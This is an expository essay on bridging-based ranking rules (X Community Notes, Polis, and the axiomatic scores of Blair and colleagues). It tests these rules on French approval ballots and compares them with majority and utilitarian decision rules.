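A second dimension might still reflect only a note's subject, or how controversial it is. To rule this out, the study left out all notes on COVID and vaccines and on Ukraine and Russia, and estimated the raters' two factors from eight other topics. With those factors fixed, it fitted the excluded notes using half of their ratings and predicted the other half. For COVID notes, the error fell from 0.3835 without viewpoint factors to 0.3348 with one and 0.2705 with two. For Ukraine notes, it fell from 0.3831 to 0.3517 and then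 to 0.2822. In both cases the second factor reduced the error more than the first. People's ratings of notes on unrelated subjects therefore contained information about their views on vaccines and the war that their position on the main axis did not.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because COVID and Ukraine notes lie furthest out on the second axis while notes on immigration and cryptocurrency lie near zero. This interpretation is uncertain because they had no direct measure of anyone's trust or politics. The second factor from the cross-topic test was also only weakly correlated with the second axis of the main model, so the two may not be the same. Region and language could also account for part of the second axis.

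The first label has better outside evidence. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compared X's single factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries, using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. The factor matched the left-right scale and partly matched a scale of hostility to elites, as one would expect if a single number has to represent two kinds of disagreement.

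The two axes also differ in shape. Among people with at least 50 ratings, the first axis has two separate peaks, much like the camps Polis looks for, while the second is a continuous gradient with no obvious place to divide it. Wojcik and colleagues presented the continuous scale as a way to avoid the assumptions of clustering, and that seems to be an advantage for the second axis. But the most active raters strongly influence where any axis lies. The top 1 percent of raters cast 23.1 percent of the ratings, and the top 10 percent cast 61.5 percent.

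Notes that divide people on the second axis rarely appear in public. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that were least politically divisive, kept only those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by their distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5 percent of the notes closest to zero and 11.7 percent of those furthest away. The minimum matters because notes far from zero on the second axis get fewer ratings, which by itself makes publication less likely. Without the minimum, the rates were 45.8 and 2.7 percent.

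In the study, these notes had low intercepts in the two-dimensional model too, so X's present rule would reject them even if its model had a second dimension. Some may simply be less helpful. But a one-dimensional model does not capture that a particular set of raters, found on both the left and the right, supports them.

To use that information, X would therefore have to change its publication rule as well as its model, and Andreou and Sirivianos don't say how. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the current rule and would probably leave even fewer notes on display. Accepting agreement across either axis would be more permissive, but it could publish a note that the left likes and the right rejects if the note united people who trust institutions with people who don't. The Topic models may already help, since a model fitted only to notes on one subject can find the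 main disagreement about that subject, whatever it is. But each still has only one factor, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that opinions on notes about Ukraine and about Israel and Gaza varied about as much along the second axis as along the first.

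## What properties should a bridging score have?

Blair and colleagues propose scoring each comment on many splits of the participants and averaging the scores, whereas Polis relies on a single split. They derive this form from three axioms, formal conditions that they think any bridging score should meet. The axioms don't determine how to score a comment on any one split, and the paper offers two methods, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean.

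### Every comment as a split

Any comment y splits the voters into those who approve it and those who don't. Another comment, x, bridges that split if many people on both sides approve x. Blair and colleagues score x on the split made by each comment in the conversation and average the results:

B(x) = (1/m) × Σ b(a₁, a₂; w).

The sum runs over all m comments. For each comment y, w is the share of voters who approve y, a₁ is the approval rate of x among those voters, and a₂ is the approval rate of x among everyone else. The function b turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It could be the product rule, the minimum rule or another rule.

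The paper illustrates this with six voters and two comments, x and y. Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve x, voters 1 and 5 approve y, and voter 6 approves neither. When the voters are split by whether they approve y, one of the two who approve y also approves x, and three of the four who don't approve y approve x. These approval rates are 50 and 75 percent, so x scores 0.375 under the product rule and 0.5 under the minimum rule. When the voters are split by whether they approve x, the approval rates for y are 25 and 50 percent, so y scores 0.125 under the product rule and 0.25 under the minimum rule.

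A comment's average also includes the split between the people who approve it and the people who don't. Both rules give the comment 0 on that split because nobody on one side approves it. This halves the scores when there are only two comments but matters little when there are a hundred.

The three axioms are:

- **Additivity.** The score on a combined set of comments is the average of the scores on its parts, weighted by their size. If x scores 0.6 on thirty comments and 0.3 on ten others, it must score 0.525 on all forty.
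- **Anonymity.** The score stays the same if voters swap ballots with each other.
- **Homogeneity.** The score stays the same if every voter is replaced by the same number of identical copies.

Together they imply the formula above. Additivity lets us split the set of comments into single comments, so the score of x must be the average of its scores against each one. Anonymity implies that the score against a single comment y can depend only on how many voters approve both, only x, only y, or neither. Homogeneity implies that only the shares of the electorate in these four groups matter, and those shares carry the same information as w, a₁ and a₂. The score against y must therefore be some function b of these three numbers.

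Each axiom rules out something that an existing platform does, even anonymity and homogeneity, which Blair and colleagues call extremely mild. Polis violates additivity because it forms its groups from all comments at once, so a few new comments can regroup everybody. Remesh's preset groups violate anonymity because a score can change if an Israeli and a Palestinian participant swap ballots. An organizer who wants to protect a particular group has good reason to reject anonymity. Polis's smoothing violates homogeneity because it gives a lower approval rate for one agreement in one vote than for a hundred in a hundred. One can defend homogeneity as an axiom about the true score, which smoothing estimates from few votes.

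### Pairwise disagreement

The first of the two scores is a modified product rule:

b = 4 × (w × a₁) × ((1 − w) × a₂).

Each term in brackets is the share of all voters who are on one side of the split and approve comment x. The product of the two terms measures how many pairs of approvers the comment connects across the split, and multiplying by 4 makes the highest possible score 1.

Unlike the product rule, pairwise disagreement takes group sizes into account. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 30 people on each side of a split approve a comment. The product rule gives about 0.43 if the sides have 70 and 30 members, and 0.36 if they have 50 each, though only the distribution of objectors differs. Pairwise disagreement gives 0.36 both times. Blair and colleagues make this property an axiom, independence of disapproving voters, but they present it as a way to stay neutral in an unresolved debate.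 One could argue that objections from both sides should count for more than objections from one, or, as some work on veto power does, that a large and united group of objectors deserves special protection.

Two more axioms then determine the formula. First, for groups of fixed size, the score must rank comments as the product rule does, so it can depend only on a₁ × a₂ and the group sizes. Second, when both groups have the same approval rate, halving that rate must divide the score by four. The score must then be a₁ × a₂ times a factor that depends on w, and independence of disapproving voters fixes that factor as w × (1 − w), up to a constant.

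The pairwise disagreement score gets its name from a second way to calculate it. Each pair of people who approve x contributes the share of all comments on which the two disagree, and the score is the sum of these shares multiplied by 4/n². In the six-voter example, voter 1 disagrees with voters 2, 3 and 4 about y, which is one of the two comments, so these three pairs contribute 1/2 each. The other pairs of approvers agree on everything. The sum is 1.5, and multiplying it by 4/n², with n = 6, gives 1/6. The split formula also gives 1/6, the average of 1/3 on the split made by y and 0 on the split made by x.

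The score is therefore proportional to the average disagreement among approvers times the square of the approval rate. Squaring gives popularity a lot of weight. A comment with 30 percent approval can match one with 40 percent only if the average disagreement among its approvers is 78 percent higher.

The square comes from the axiom about halving approval rates. If the axiom instead requires that halving both rates halves the score, and the score must still reward an even distribution of approvers, the result is harmonic pairwise disagreement, which is the original score divided by the approval rate. Blair and colleagues consider the two versions of the axiom equally natural, so a designer still has to decide how much approval should count relative to pluralism.

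### The p-mean

The other proposal averages the approval rates on the two sides of a split:

b = (w × a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) × a₂ᵖ)^(1/p).

The number p, which can be at most 1, sets how much a low rate on one side pulls the average down. When p is 1, the formula gives the overall approval rate, whatever the split. As p falls, the lower rate counts for more, and at minus infinity the score equals the lower rate, which is the minimum rule. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so a₁ʷ × a₂¹⁻ʷ is used instead. On the split made by y in the example, x scores 0.67 at p = 1, 0.66 at p = 0, 0.64 at p = −1 and 0.50 at minus infinity.

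Apart from a constant factor, p-means with p of at most 1 are the only scores that satisfy three axioms. First, the score must come from a weighted sum of the two groups' transformed approval rates. Second, halving both rates must halve the score. Third, for a given number of approvers, the score must be highest when both groups approve at the same rate. The axioms don't determine which p to use within this range. Blair and colleagues use minus infinity in their main experiments.

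These are the full scores for the six voters, including the split that each comment makes itself:

| Score | x (4 approvers) | y (2 approvers) |
|---|---|---|
| p-mean, p = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| p-mean, p = −1 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| p-mean, p = −∞ | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Harmonic pairwise disagreement | 0.25 | 0.17 |

All five prefer x, by margins that range from three to one under pairwise disagreement to three to two under its harmonic variant.

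With a fixed pair of groups, the choice between multiplying and taking the minimum may not matter much in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applied both to Polis data with two opinion groups and found that the results track each other closely. When scores are averaged over many splits, the two rules also differ in how they weight each split. The minimum rule weights all splits equally, while pairwise disagreement gives less weight to lopsided ones, because its factor 4 × w × (1 − w) is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for a split of 10 to 90 and about 0.04 for a split of 1 to 99.

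This gives single voters surprising power under the minimum rule. Suppose only one of a hundred voters approves comment y, and sixty approve x. On the split made by y, x scores about 0.60 if that one voter also approves x, and 0 if not, because the approval rate in the group of one is then zero. Under pairwise disagreement, the voter can change the score on that split by only about 0.02. Somebody could exploit the minimum rule by submitting many comments that nobody else would approve. Blair and colleagues say it is safe to ignore comments with hardly any approval, and a platform that uses the minimum rule probably needs to do so.

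### Tests on French elections

Blair and colleagues compared their scores with the Polis method on approval ballots from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. The ballots came from experiments at a few polling stations, where people could cast an unofficial approval ballot in addition to their official vote. The 2007 experiment covered six polling stations in three towns, according to *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010). The results therefore don't represent France as a whole, but nearly complete ballots on a familiar set of candidates are rare and useful.

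The table shows the five candidates that the minimum rule, averaged over all splits, ranks highest in each election.

| Election | Candidate | Approval rate | Rank by minimum rule | Rank by pairwise disagreement | Rank by Polis method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Chevènement | 30% | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2002 | Jospin | 40% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2002 | Bayrou | 33% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2002 | Chirac | 36% | 4 | 2 | 5 |
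| 2002 | Mamère | 29% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2007 | Bayrou | 47% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2007 | Royal | 41% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2007 | "Laguiller" | 43% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2007 | Besancenot | 22% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2007 | Voynet | 16% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In 2007, François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval rate and came first under both new scores, but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12. It ranked Dominique Voynet, whose approval rate was a third of his, fourth. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the particular groups that the clustering produced. With only twelve candidates, votes on Bayrou probably helped to form those groups. A group made up largely of people who didn't approve of him would be enough to make his product very low.

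The Polis method's winner in 2007 was probably Nicolas Sarkozy, not the Trotskyist Arlette Laguiller. *Improved voting systems in France 2000-*, a comparison of election results under different rules, puts Sarkozy second on approval that year with 45 percent, just behind Bayrou. The paper that names Laguiller as the winner gives her 43 percent, which fits Sarkozy much better, so someone seems to have swapped the two names. If so, the Polis method preferred the right-wing candidate, who went on to win the presidency, to the centrist Bayrou.

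Bayrou's rank of 11th depends on one run of the clustering, which Blair and colleagues did with their own version of the Polis software. They tested this version on a real Polis conversation with 371 comments. Their scores matched the official ones when they used the groups Polis reported. When they clustered the participants again, the rankings still largely agreed, but the score of at least one comment changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another run might therefore have given Bayrou a very different result, which is a reason not to rely on one split.

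The 2002 results are less favorable to pairwise disagreement. It ranks the five candidates in exactly the order of their approval rates, so among them it adds nothing to approval voting. This happens because the formula squares the approval rate. Average disagreement among a candidate's approvers ranged only from about 0.22 to 0.30, a difference of about 36 percent, while Jean-Pierre Chevènement would have needed a 78 percent advantage on that measure to overtake Lionel Jospin. The minimum rule and the Polis method both put Chevènement first.

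Blair and colleagues also plot each candidate's approval rate against the average disagreement among that candidate's approvers. In 2007, Bayrou beats the Polis method's winner on both measures. But this comparison favors pairwise disagreement, because its score is calculated from exactly these two measures, so its winner can never be worse than another candidate on both. The plot is a fairer test of the minimum rule, which has no such guarantee.

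The methods mostly agreed on three smaller sets of complete ballots, two from groups judging posters and one from a group choosing tutorials. The two new scores had the same winner each time, and the Polis method had a different winner once.

### Missing votes

Blair and colleagues tested how much missing votes matter by deleting votes from the French ballots and comparing each method's new ranking with its original one. They kept between 5 and 95 percent of the votes and repeated each test twenty times. When they deleted votes at random, the rankings from both new scores stayed close to the originals, while the Polis method became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained. When they simulated how Polis chooses which comments to show, the Polis method's rankings at low voting rates tended towards the reverse of its original ones.

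In the Polis datasets that the paper cites, the median share of votes present is 15.5 percent, well within the range where the Polis method did badly. But the simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because it has only twelve candidates. Someone who has voted on 15 percent of them has cast about two votes, and the method requires seven. If each vote is kept with a probability of 15 percent, only about two of the 2,836 voters from 2007 would still have seven votes. Real conversations have many more comments, so participants can reach seven votes even if they skip most comments. In Gelauff's collection of conversations, the median was 32.5 votes per participant. A simulation with a hundred or more comments would be a better test.

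The new scores don't need clustering, but they need people who have voted on both comments in a pair. Blair and colleagues prove that the estimates become accurate as the number of voters grows, and that the number needed rises only slowly with the number of comments. Their proof assumes that whether people vote on a comment doesn't depend on their opinions. The guarantee is also very weak at realistic sizes. For 54 comments, with at least 15 percent of people voting on each and approval rates between 15 and 85 percent, the formula requires about 1.9 billion voters to keep the error in a pairwise disagreement score below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. For the minimum rule, it requires about 6.6 million. These are worst-case figures, and Blair and colleagues rely on the experiments to show that far fewer voters are enough.

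### The Seattle conversation

The 54 comments in that calculation match a real case, a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. It had 339 voters and 15.7 percent of the possible votes, so on average only about eight people had voted on both comments in any given pair. Each method chose a different winner:

- Pairwise disagreement chose a comment calling the measure a good but imperfect start on income inequality, with 72 percent approval.
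- The minimum rule chose a comment that businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage, with 63 percent.
- The Polis method chose a warning that customers would face higher prices and might spend less, with 59 percent.

Blair and colleagues suggest that the minimum rule's choice looks the most bridging, because its approvers are spread most evenly across the range of opinion. It also has more approval, and more disagreement among its approvers, than the Polis method's choice. But the comment takes a clear side in the argument over raising the minimum wage, while the Polis method's choice expresses a worry of the other side. Most participants may simply have favored the increase. Nobody asked them which comment they would accept as common ground, so the test shows that the methods differ but not which is right.

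### Near-duplicate comments

Since every comment makes one split and every split counts equally, people can give a disagreement more weight by writing more comments about it. Suppose that a hundred voters have commented on housing and transport, and that each topic splits them 50 to 50. Two proposals, P and Q, have 60 approvers each. The approvers of P divide 30 to 30 on housing and 50 to 10 on transport. Those of Q divide 45 to 15 on housing and 30 to 30 on transport. Pairwise disagreement gives these scores:

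| Proposal | Housing split | Transport split | Average with one comment on each topic | Average with nine on housing and one on transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Q | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With one comment on each topic, Q wins. If we add eight rewordings of the housing comment and everyone votes on them as they did on the original, the weight of the housing split rises from 50 to 90 percent and P wins. Adding just one rewording puts P narrowly ahead. The winner under the minimum rule changes in the same way.

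People can also lower a comment's score by adding copies of it. Everyone who approves a comment is on the same side of the split made by its copy, so each copy adds a zero to the average. In the six-voter example, if x appears four times and y once, pairwise disagreement gives x about 0.07 and y about 0.09. Y now beats x with two approvers to x's four, although nobody's opinion of either comment has changed. Under the minimum rule, three copies of x are enough to put y ahead.

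Large conversations offer some protection. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 128 comments, so ten extra rewordings would make up about 7 percent of the splits. In about half of the conversations whose settings are known, comments appeared only after a moderator had accepted them, and moderators can reject copies. Blair and colleagues rely partly on such moderation, and they argue that contentious issues naturally attract more comments. Their argument is reasonable if the comments come from many independent people, but one determined participant can also post many comments on the same issue. Copies affect Polis's own method too, because they add to the variation from which it builds its map.

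*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a remedy for a similar problem, in which attackers flood a news feed with variations of one message. If every post has equal weight, the attackers' share of the feed approaches 100 percent as they add posts. In the simplest version of the remedy, duplicates are grouped and share the weight of a single post. Because similarity is a matter of degree, the method repeats this for many definitions of "similar" and averages the weights, which limits the attackers' gain however many copies they post. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) solves a related problem by giving less weight to options that closely resemble others.

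In the table above, such weights would return housing and transport to 50 percent each, and Q would win again. But they would violate additivity, which requires the score on all ten comments to be nine tenths of the score on the housing comments plus one tenth of the score on the transport comment. No score can satisfy additivity and also discount duplicates. Blair and colleagues suggest weighting the splits by how substantial people or language models rate each comment. This would already depart from their equal weights, and would help against platitudes but not against nine substantial comments that all make the same point. Since anyone can now easily generate rewordings, additivity seems to be the axiom to give up.

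### Divisiveness and polarization

Picking the least divisive option is not a substitute for using a bridging score, because a comment that everybody rejects is neither divisive nor bridging. Divisiveness is also hard to define. Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, studies methods that identify the most divisive proposals when each voter ranks all of them.

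Endriss shows a flaw in the obvious way to measure divisiveness, which is to see how much a proposal's position varies across voters' rankings. In his example, two voters rank five proposals and both put the same one, e, last. Its position doesn't vary, so it counts as the least divisive. When 120 more voters join, one for each possible ranking, e becomes the most divisive, even though the newcomers favor no proposal over another and so shouldn't affect the comparison. This happens because the newcomers move every proposal's average position close to the middle, and the original voters' two last places for e are further from that average than the positions they gave any other proposal.

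Endriss also proves that some reasonable conditions cannot hold together. Suppose one voter ranks three proposals a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Both put b in the middle, so b shouldn't be among the most divisive. Proposals a and c are in symmetrical positions, so a method that treats voters and proposals equally must select both as most divisive. But a and b are next to each other in both rankings, which makes them what voting theory calls clones. If similar proposals deserve similar treatment, b should be selected too, which contradicts the first step.

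The proof depends on a strict version of the condition on clones, which Endriss suggests relaxing. It also concerns rankings, and Endriss leaves approval ballots to future work, so it doesn't show that the scores of Blair and colleagues are inconsistent. But those scores have trouble with duplicates for a similar reason: treating near-copies sensibly conflicts with another condition that looks harmless by itself.

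As Blair and colleagues acknowledge, their scores also fail to distinguish polarization from diversity. A polarized electorate has a few internally united camps that oppose each other, while people in a diverse one hold many different combinations of views. Suppose there are 100 voters and two comments, each approved by 50 people. In the polarized case, the same 50 people approve both comments and the rest approve neither. In the diverse case, 25 people approve both, 25 only the first, 25 only the second, and 25 neither. If 60 percent of each group approves x, each comment splits x's approvers 30 to 30 in both cases. So x gets the same scores in both, 0.36 on each split under pairwise disagreement and 0.60 under the minimum rule, even though it brings opposing camps together only in the polarized case.

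The scores miss this because additivity restricts them to one comment at a time, and camps are visible only across several comments. Polis's clustering is unstable, but it uses the votes on all comments jointly.

Blair and colleagues suggest that measuring disagreement between two voters by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between their sets of votes, could give more credit for bridging polarized voters. With yes-or-no votes, it seems to give less. The distance is then proportional to the square root of the number of comments on which two people disagree, and taking the root shrinks large disagreements relative to small ones. In the example, the average disagreement between two approvers of x is about 0.5 in both electorates. Taking the square root of each pair's disagreement leaves the average at about 0.5 in the polarized electorate but raises it to about 0.6 in the diverse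 one. Squaring would have the intended effect, since the averages would then be about 0.5 and 0.38, respectively.

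## When do bridging, majority and utilitarian rules disagree, and at what cost?

With fixed groups, a bridging rule can rank options A and B differently from a simple count of approvals only if one group favors A and another favors B. If A has a higher approval rate than B in every group, it also has more approvals in total, and both the minimum and the product of its group approval rates are higher.

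Majority rule and the utilitarian rule disagree for a different reason. They can choose differently between two options only if some people have more at stake than others, which approval ballots can't show. If voters care only about whether they approve of the chosen option, majority rule compares the number who approve only A with the number who approve only B. The difference between those numbers equals the difference in total approvals, because people who approve both add one to each total. Majority rule and approval voting therefore always choose the same option in this case.

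### The case for majority rule

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule meets four conditions for choosing between two options. The rule must give a result for every combination of votes, ignore who cast which vote (anonymity), and treat both options alike (neutrality). Gaining a supporter must never hurt an option, and must break a tie in its favor (positive responsiveness). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar proof for approval voting, with a stronger form of anonymity.

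Bridging rules don't fit May's framework because they use information beyond the votes on the two options. Rules that use preset groups, as on Remesh, violate anonymity. The scores of Blair and colleagues preserve it, but they need votes on other matters. If a conversation has only two comments and everyone approves exactly one of them, both comments score zero under the minimum rule and under pairwise disagreement, even if the vote is 99 to 1, because each comment's approvers are all on the same side of every split. A defender of bridging can accept May's proof and reply that it matters who supports an option.

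A second argument for majority rule is that it can give everyone the best chance of getting their way. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves a result due to the political scientist Douglas Rae. If everyone gains 1 when the decision matches their vote and 0 when it doesn't, and everyone is equally likely to favor either option, majority rule gives each person the highest expected benefit. This is because it always satisfies the larger group, and everyone has the same chance of being in that group.

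This reasoning fails if the same people always vote together. If fixed blocs of 60 and 40 disagree on everything, majority rule still satisfies the most people, but it is no longer the best rule for each individual, because the bloc of 40 loses every vote.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has equal stakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that if stakes vary, the rule with the highest total benefit is a weighted majority, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. If each of the 40 has twice as much at stake as each of the 60, the weighted vote is 80 to 60 and the smaller bloc should win.

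A group can't simply ask people how much they have at stake, because they may exaggerate. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that if there are two options and no voter can ever gain by lying, a rule that treats all voters alike must ignore how strongly people feel. Ordinary majority rule is the best of such rules if people's preferences are independent, or if one person's strong preference makes similar preferences more likely in others.

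A rule that follows the majority only when it is large enough, and otherwise tosses a coin, can be better for everyone if members of the minority tend to have more at stake. Suppose a decision would benefit two people by 1 each and harm a third by 3. Adopting it causes a net loss of 1, while a coin toss loses half as much on average. Letting the third person win would be better still, but a rule under which the smaller side wins gives people a reason to vote against what they want. Schmitz and Tröger assume that, before the vote, everyone is equally likely to end up in the minority, so their result doesn't cover permanent blocs either.

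Condorcet's jury theorem also supports majority rule on grounds of accuracy. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and voters judge independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each of 101 people is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

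All three assumptions can fail. Some questions have no correct answer. If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, the same majority is right about 2 percent of the time. If voters copy a few opinion leaders, a large electorate is no more reliable than a small group. Independence also fails when camps vote as blocs, which is when people usually propose bridging rules.

### The case for adding up benefits

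The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for measuring the value of an outcome by the sum of individual benefits. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents it with little mathematics. The argument has two premises. The first is expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Harsanyi applies this both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. The second premise, ex-ante Pareto, is that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, and that one is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

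Suppose that a council can give Ann and Bob one benefit each. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides whether both get their benefit or neither does. Under the second, it decides which of them gets one. Ann has a 50 percent chance either way, and so does Bob, so by the second premise the plans are equally good. By the first premise, each plan is worth the average of its two possible outcomes. Therefore

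value(both) + value(neither) = value(only Ann) + value(only Bob).

If we set the value of "neither" at zero, the value of benefiting both is the sum of the values of benefiting each alone.

The two plans are not equal under the minimum rule. If a benefit counts as 1 and Ann and Bob are treated as two groups, the lowest benefit under the first plan is either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Under the second plan, it is always 0. Someone who judges each outcome by its lowest benefit therefore prefers the first plan.

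Many people share that preference because the second plan is certain to leave somebody out. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the Pareto premise for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles. Rejecting it for gambles, however, can mean choosing a plan that gives everyone worse chances. If the first plan's chance of success fell to 45 percent, its average minimum would be 0.45, compared with 0 for the second plan. The minimum rule would still favor the first plan, although both Ann and Bob would have better chances under the second.

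Harsanyi's theorem shows only that overall value is a weighted sum of each person's benefit, and the weights depend on the units in which we measure that benefit. If approval is the benefit, averaging the approval rates of a group of 90 and a group of 10 also gives a weighted sum, in which each member of the small group counts nine times as much as each member of the large group. Harsanyi's two premises allow this rule, and excluding it requires the further condition that everyone counts equally.

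The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed another objection, that the numbers in the theorem come from people's attitudes to gambles and may not measure how well off people are. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi against it.

Even if the numbers do measure well-being, a utilitarian rule needs a common unit. Setting each person's favorite option at 1 and least favorite at 0 would provide one, but it treats a small preference like a desperate need. In the first worked example, this scaling changes the utilitarian winner from option Z to option X. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the related problem of expensive tastes, where it may be unfair to treat a modest person who is satisfied with cheap food and someone who is satisfied only with caviar as equally well off. Measuring income, health or other resources avoids some of these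 difficulties, though people may value the same resources differently.

Majority rule doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an option, and neither does any rule that uses approval ballots, including the minimum and product rules. But a bridging rule can sometimes give a group with more at stake the extra weight a utilitarian would give it. For example, averaging the approval rates of a group of 90 and a group of 10 gives each member of the smaller group nine times as much weight, which is right on utilitarian grounds if each of them has nine times as much at stake. Without evidence about stakes, there is no reason to expect weights based on group size to be right.

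### The case for bridging

One argument for bridging is based on consent. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) asks how many people should have to agree before a group acts. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers the costs a person can expect from decisions others make against their wishes. These costs fall as the required number rises, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody willingly accepts a cost they could prevent. But bargaining becomes slower and more costly. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that if bargaining costs were the only costs, they would be lowest under a dictator.

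A rule that requires support in each of several groups is meant to give some of the protection of unanimity with less bargaining. It treats a group's approval rate as a substitute for its members' consent, so people who object to an option that most of their group accepts have no more protection than under majority rule. The argument also supports requiring a minimum level of approval in each group better than it supports ranking the options, since even the top-ranked option may have little approval.

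A second argument is stability. A group that loses every vote may stop cooperating, leave or resist, so the larger group may gain by accepting an option it likes less. This assumes the smaller group's cooperation is worth the sacrifice, and that members of the larger group won't become equally dissatisfied when their favorites keep losing.

Majority rule protects losers in its own way when majorities are unstable. Suppose three equal groups, A, B and C, divide a budget of 100 by majority vote. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then make a better offer to A or C. A group that loses one vote can join the next majority, as long as voters are willing to change partners.

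The case for bridging is strongest in situations like one that Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, where a jurisdiction has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters. It regularly votes on white supremacy, which every white voter supports and every black voter opposes. Everyone has one vote, yet the black voters clearly have a complaint.

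Ingham and Kolodny list several interpretations of that complaint, and these favor different remedies. If the complaint is that black voters never get what they want, a rule could give them their way on a third of the decisions. If it is that the policies oppress them, the direct remedy is a set of rights that no vote can remove. If it is that white voters as a group decide everything and black voters as a group decide nothing, a bridging rule fits better, because it lets each group block what the other wants. But blocking new policies does little to help people who need to end an existing one.

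### How much approval the minimum rule can give up

The number of approvals lost by using the minimum rule has a simple upper limit. If there are two groups, the larger with a share w of all voters, and the winner's approval rate is b in the group that approves it least, then its total approval rate is at least b, because its approval rate is at least b in each group.

Any rival must have an approval rate of b or less in at least one group, or it would have won. It loses the fewest approvals if that group is the smaller one. The rival can then have, at most, the approval of the whole larger group and a share b of the smaller one, for a total of

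w + (1 − w) × b.

Subtracting the winner's guaranteed total, b, leaves w × (1 − b), so the minimum rule loses at most this share of all voters' approvals.

The limit depends mostly on b, as three options in an electorate of 90 and 10 show.

| Option | Approvers among the 90 | Approvers among the 10 | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| C | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0.80 |

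If A and B are the only options, the minimum rule picks B, which has a ninth of A's approvals. The loss is 80 percentage points, almost the maximum of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81. The product rule also picks B, by 0.01 to 0. (Polis would rank A first if everyone voted, because the smoothed products are about 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B.)

If the choice is between A and C, the minimum rule picks C and gives up only 10 points. Against any rival to C, the loss could not have exceeded 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 points. The same rule applied to the same groups can therefore lose a great many points or fairly few, depending on the options.

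Intensity of preference could still justify either choice. Moving from A to C loses 18 approvals in the larger group and gains 8 in the smaller one. If all approvals within a group are worth the same, C has a higher total benefit than A when an approval in the small group is worth more than 2.25 times one in the large group. For B to be better than A, that ratio would have to exceed 81. A ratio above 2.25 is plausible for a policy that mostly affects the small group, but one above 81 would require extraordinary circumstances.

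With more than two groups, the limit is (1 − s) × (1 − b), where s is the share of the smallest group. Recognizing smaller groups therefore raises the limit, and it can also lower b, which raises the limit further.

Approval voting has a corresponding drawback. Suppose another option has 80 approvers in the large group and 9 in the small one, or 89 in total. Approval voting still picks A, which has 90, even though nobody in the small group approves of A and 90 percent of that group approves of the other option.

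Approval counts also don't measure a statement's quality. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* used a language model to measure ambiguity in four Polis datasets, and found no correlation or a negative one between ambiguity and bridging scores. Statements in these datasets therefore don't seem to get high bridging scores mainly by being vague enough for each side to read in its own way. But a clear statement can still be trivial, and ambiguity may work differently when politicians draft a law with their opponents in mind.

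### Why one vote counts for more in a small group

One vote changes the approval rate of a group of 10 nine times as much as that of a group of 90. If the score is the average of the two rates, a vote in the smaller group therefore always has nine times the effect. Under the minimum rule, only votes in the group with the lower rate affect the score, unless changes in the other group's votes bring its rate below that.

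Under the product rule, the ratio is

9 × (approval rate in the large group) / (approval rate in the small group).

If 90 percent of the large group and 30 percent of the small group approve an option, one more approval in the small group raises the score 27 times as much as one more in the large group.

By May's standard this is unfair, because the same vote has a different effect depending on who casts it. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that formally unequal procedures are sometimes necessary for political equality. In his view, someone who usually agrees with the majority has more power than someone in a persistent minority, even without controlling how others vote. Giving the minority extra weight would then correct an existing inequality.

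Ingham and Kolodny doubt that individual members of the minority have less voting power. In their example, a white voter wins with 2,000,000 others. A black voter who switched sides would win with 2,000,001 others, so the two votes would contribute almost equally to the result. A single white voter also could not change the outcome by switching sides, because the other white voters would still vote as before. Ingham and Kolodny compare the white voter to a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

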